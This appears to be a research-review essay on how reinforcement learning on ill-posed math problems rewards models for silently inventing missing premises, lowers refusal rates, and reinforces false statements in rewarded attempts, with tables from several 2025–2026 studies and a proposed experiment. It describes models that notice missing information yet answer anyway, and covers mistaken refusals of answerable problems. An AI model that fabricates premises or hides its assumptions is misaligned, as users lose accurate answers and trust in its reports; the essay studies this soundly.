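Correcting the label fixes a well-posed problem that has a wrong answer, but an ill-posed problem has no answer that should be rewarded. If training rewards one anyway, it reinforces the model for supplying something that the problem left out.

### Rewarding an invented premise

*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an incomplete problem. In the original problem, a contest has ten questions, with 5 points for each right answer and 2 points off for each wrong one. Olivia answers every question and scores 29, so she got seven right. The altered version gives only her score and the rule that right answers add points and wrong ones subtract them. The number she got right now depends on the missing point values. It is three if a right answer earns 12 points and a wrong one loses 1, and nine if the values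 are 4 and 7.

Suppose a generator writes the altered version with 7 as the reference answer, and a solver attempts it eight times. In three attempts, the solver assumes the values 5 and 2 without saying so and answers 7. In a fourth, it states the same assumption and answers 7. In two others, it points out that the scoring rule is missing, and in the last two it assumes other values and gets other answers. GRPO gives each of the four attempts that answer 7 an advantage of +1 and each of the others −1. It therefore penalizes pointing out the missing rule as much as assuming other values, and rewards stating the assumption no more than leaving it unstated.

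This much follows from the reward formula. It is less certain that the model learns a general habit of filling gaps, since it might only become more likely to assume 5 and 2 in problems about contests. Such a habit also might not survive later training. The available experiments test only indirectly whether the habit forms and whether it lasts.

### Ordinary training and refusals

Song and colleagues use the term "hallucination tax" for models refusing less often after reinforcement learning. They trained four models on ordinary competition problems from DeepScaleR with the listed answers, not on mislabeled ill-posed problems, and then tested the models on unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three refused 1% or fewer after training.

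The likely cause is that refusing an answerable problem never earns a reward. If every training problem has an answer, the model refuses less often and sees no examples of when refusing is right. An experiment by Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* supports this explanation. When they penalized mistaken refusals without including any unsolvable problems, their models stopped refusing altogether.

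The average refusal rates of the models in the hallucination-tax study started between about 0% and 20%, so they had little room to fall. DeepScaleR also contains some ill-posed problems, such as the question about the length of Julie's speech, which has a range of acceptable answers. Such problems may have contributed to the drop, but the study didn't measure how many there were.

Tong and colleagues score responses to incomplete problems from 0, for silently inventing the missing information, to 100, for asking for it. Training only on answerable problems lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 22.8 to 8.7. But when the prompt invited the model to reply "I don't know", it refused 74.1% of unanswerable word problems after this training, compared with 72.6% before. So it could still recognize many of them, and training had mainly changed how it responded when the prompt didn't offer that option.

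Song and colleagues' prompts contained the same invitation, yet their models rarely refused. The difference may come from Tong and colleagues first fine-tuning their Qwen model on their own synthetic data. They skipped this step for their Llama model, and its score rose slightly, from 3.3 to 6.2. However, the Llama model's accuracy also fell on two of three mathematics tests, so it may not be a good example of successful training.

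Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning generally reduces or increases made-up answers. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which fine-tuning followed by RLVR reduced them and another in which reinforcement learning often increased them, even after fine-tuning.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

To restore refusals, Song and colleagues had o3-mini make some of the training problems unanswerable. It could delete a key condition, make one vague, add an unrealistic one, change the question to one about something absent from the problem, or delete the question. If none of these changes suited a problem, o3-mini could leave it as it was. The model being trained received a reward of 1 for answering an ordinary problem correctly or for responding "I don't know" to an altered one, and 0 otherwise.

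The table compares ordinary training with training in which altered problems replaced 10% of the data. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, altered contest problems | 1 → 73 | 2 → 90 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 75 |
| Refusals, word problems | 1 → 81 | 8 → 85 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 79 |
| Refusals, factual questions | 1 → 94 | 9 → 99 | 16 → 35 | 1 → 70 |
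| Accuracy, GSM8K | 90 → 88 | 90 → 85 | 80 → 80 | 83 → 79 |
| Accuracy, MATH-500 | 70 → 70 | 72 → 72 | 70 → 70 | 43 → 40 |
| Accuracy, OlympiadBench | 25 → 23 | 25 → 23 | 23 → 22 | 11 → 9 |
| Accuracy, Minerva | 24 → 22 | 23 → 19 | 17 → 17 | 17 → 19 |
| Accuracy, AMC 2023 | 55 → 47 | 57 → 50 | 57 → 47 | 15 → 12 |

The results on factual questions are the best evidence that a way of responding can spread beyond the kind of problem used in training, since all the training problems were mathematical. If refusing can spread, filling gaps might too. But the study tested accuracy only on mathematical problems, so it can't rule out that the model learned to refuse factual questions in general, which would produce equally good scores on the unanswerable ones.

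The model with 1.5 billion parameters barely responded to the 10% share, but its average refusal rate reached about 90% at 30%, so small models can evidently learn to refuse with enough examples. In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained another 1.5-billion-parameter model on equal numbers of complete and incomplete problems, and supplied the missing premise whenever it asked. The share of incomplete problems it detected rose from 4.6% to 90.8%. Fine-tuning on the same data reached only 64.6%.

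At the 10% share, most of the accuracy losses were five points or fewer, but the losses on the AMC were larger. Mistaken refusals probably don't explain all of this, because the smallest model lost ten points there even though it hardly ever refused unanswerable problems. The test has only 40 questions, so chance may have contributed.

Larger shares of unanswerable problems cost more. Tong and colleagues varied the share in short training runs:

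| Share of incomplete problems | Score on incomplete problems | GSM8K accuracy | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.3 | 92.5% | 63.3% |
| 30% | 43.8 | 90.1% | 60.8% |
| 50% | 53.2 | 82.1% | 52.6% |

### Checking that a problem is unanswerable

Deliberately unanswerable problems also need a validity check. Song and colleagues' reviewers judged 86.93% of o3-mini's altered problems correct but only 66.78% of GPT-4o's, many of which were still answerable or obviously broken. The reviewers agreed with each other only moderately.

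If an altered problem still has an answer, training rewards "I don't know" and penalizes the correct solution. At o3-mini's error rate, up to 1.3% of the training data could have this fault when altered problems make up 10% of it, and up to 6.5% when they make up half. This might explain part of the accuracy loss when the share of altered problems is higher, but nobody has tested this.

A program can prove that some puzzles have no solution. For example, one puzzle in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* is to make 24 from a set of numbers by arithmetic, and a program checks it by trying every possible expression. For contest problems, a model has to judge whether the conditions contradict each other. If it doesn't find the contradiction, the system tells it what the contradiction was supposed to be and asks again, which makes it easier for a faulty problem to pass.

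Tong and colleagues compared their model-based filter with human labels on 556 candidate problems. Of the problems the filter accepted as unanswerable, 94.4% really were.

### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

A model that answers an incomplete problem may well have noticed that information is missing. Fan and colleagues removed a number from each of 582 grade-school problems. In 95.5% of its responses, DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt about whether the problem could be solved, usually by about the second step, but it declined to answer only 16.5% of the problems. Its responses to the incomplete problems averaged 3,246 tokens, compared with 1,226 for the complete versions. GPT-4o, which had no special training in long reasoning, declined to answer 46.9% of the incomplete problems and used about 200 tokens on either version.

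Training that rewarded answers and never refusals could explain this pattern. But the models differ in many other ways, and the reasoning model o1 declined 55.7% of the problems, more than GPT-4o.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, tested whether training can change this behavior. They used GRPO on a mixture of complete and incomplete problems, and rewarded the models for declining the incomplete ones:

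| Measure, before → after training | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete problems declined | 21.1% → 63.6% | 18.6% → 52.7% |
| Tokens per incomplete problem | 2,839 → 1,200 | 2,606 → 1,765 |
| Accuracy on complete problems | 97.5% → 96.1% | 91.8% → 90.3% |
| Hard problems solved at least once in eight attempts | 86.4% → 86.9% | 76.7% → 77.8% |

The gains on hard problems are two and five problems out of 450, so they could be due to chance, but learning to decline seems to have done little harm on these problems. The Qwen model's responses to them also became about a fifth shorter.

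Telling the untrained models to check for missing information first worked about as well, and they declined 65.8% and 52.7% of incomplete problems. Gu and colleagues got higher rates, 72.4% and 88.5%, by training the models to state whether a problem was answerable before trying to solve it. This training shortened responses to incomplete problems to about 350 tokens. Accuracy on complete problems fell to 93.4% and 86.8%, partly because the models declined some of them.

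Other rewards distinguish between ways of handling missing information. In Tong and colleagues' main method, asking for the missing premise earns 1, an answer in terms of the unknown quantity 0.6 and a plain refusal 0.3. An openly stated assumption earns −0.3 and a silent one −1. Qwen3-8B scored 51.7 on incomplete problems after this training, compared with 48.7 after training that rewarded only "I don't know". The advantage is small, and the score used the same scale as the reward. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) likewise rewards a 3-billion-parameter model for explaining what is missing as well as for declining to answer.

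In the study by Peng, Chen and colleagues, training on unsolvable problems raised Qwen3-4B's detection of such problems from 38.8% to 87.5% and its accuracy on solvable ones from 43.4% to 69.4%. Practice could account for much of the gain in accuracy, because most of the test problems were puzzles of the same kinds as those in training. On recent AIME problems, accuracy rose only from 67.9% to 69.6%.

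### Learning from answers to ill-posed problems

All of these methods reward the model for handling a gap well. Fan and colleagues came closest to testing the harmful case, in which a model learns from responses that fill the gap. They used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to formulas with undefined variables, such as a request for the value of ln(*a* + *b*). R1 had declined only 6% of these formulas. The fine-tuned model then declined fewer incomplete grade-school problems and wrote longer responses to both complete and incomplete ones.

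Fifty examples were enough to change the model's behavior, but the experiment doesn't show that the missing values caused the change. Fan and colleagues didn't fine-tune a second copy on 50 of R1's responses to well-posed problems, which might have had the same effect by teaching the model to imitate R1's long, hesitant style.

### False statements in successful attempts

Reinforcement learning can also make a model's hallucinations persist. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six models with GRPO on questions about stories and general knowledge. They looked for attempts that reached the right answer but contained a false statement along the way. For example, a model might correctly answer "Mount Everest" after stating that the mountain is in Arizona. GRPO reinforces the whole attempt, including the false statement.

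The team turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question that included it as an option, and measured how often the model chose it at different points in training. The rate rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points after a successful attempt containing the statement, but by only 0.17 points for false statements that the models made about questions outside the training set. In another version, the correct choice was "None of the above", and the models chose it 7.23 points less often after the false statement had been reinforced.

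The effect lasted through a second pass over the training data. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model reduced it by only 0.52 points. The model learned statements it had retracted later in the same attempt just as well as the others. The effect was strongest for questions with few successful attempts, where GRPO gives each success a larger advantage. Pipelines that favor hard problems select many such questions.

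If a model invented a scoring rule in a rewarded attempt at the contest problem, training would reinforce the rule in the same way, so the model might well retain it. But Atmakuru and Goyal studied particular false facts, not a habit of filling gaps. Also, a model that chooses a false option in a test wouldn't necessarily state it unprompted.

Research on supervised fine-tuning gives another reason to be cautious about claiming that models learn a general habit of answering. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, taught models invented facts and tested whether they still knew real ones. Facts about realistic names caused much forgetting, while facts about random strings caused almost none, even with a million of them. The names shouldn't matter if training on unfamiliar facts mainly taught a model to answer regardless of what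 it knew, so the result points to interference between similar names. However, the study measured errors on questions the models had previously answered correctly, not answers to unanswerable ones.

### An experiment to isolate the effect

None of these studies rewards a model for filling gaps in ill-posed problems and compares the result with the effect of ordinary wrong labels. A suitable experiment would train four copies of one model on mostly identical data, with a fifth of the problems differing as follows:

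| Copy | Problems | Response that earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | Complete | The correct answer |
| Wrong labels | Complete | A wrong answer that the model sometimes gives |
| Rewarded assumptions | A premise removed | The answer to the original problem |
| Rewarded refusals | A premise removed | "I don't know" |

The second and third copies should earn rewards equally often, because a label that the model never matches has no direct effect in GRPO. The missing premises would therefore have to be ones the model sometimes guesses, as it might in the erased-number problem if it remembers the contest version. Song and colleagues' altered problems would be a convenient source, since the originals have listed answers.

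Ordinary training can push refusals close to zero, leaving no room for a further drop. All four copies should therefore start from a model that already refuses unanswerable questions reliably, or train on a small, equal share of correctly labeled unanswerable problems. The tests should include both answerable and unanswerable questions on subjects outside the training data. They should also compare prompts with and without an invitation to say "I don't know", and record response length and whether the responses state their assumptions.

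If the copy rewarded for assumptions refuses less often than the copy with wrong labels, even in unrelated subjects, ill-posed problems do a different kind of harm from wrong labels. If the two refuse equally often, a developer could treat ill-posed problems as another source of wrong labels.
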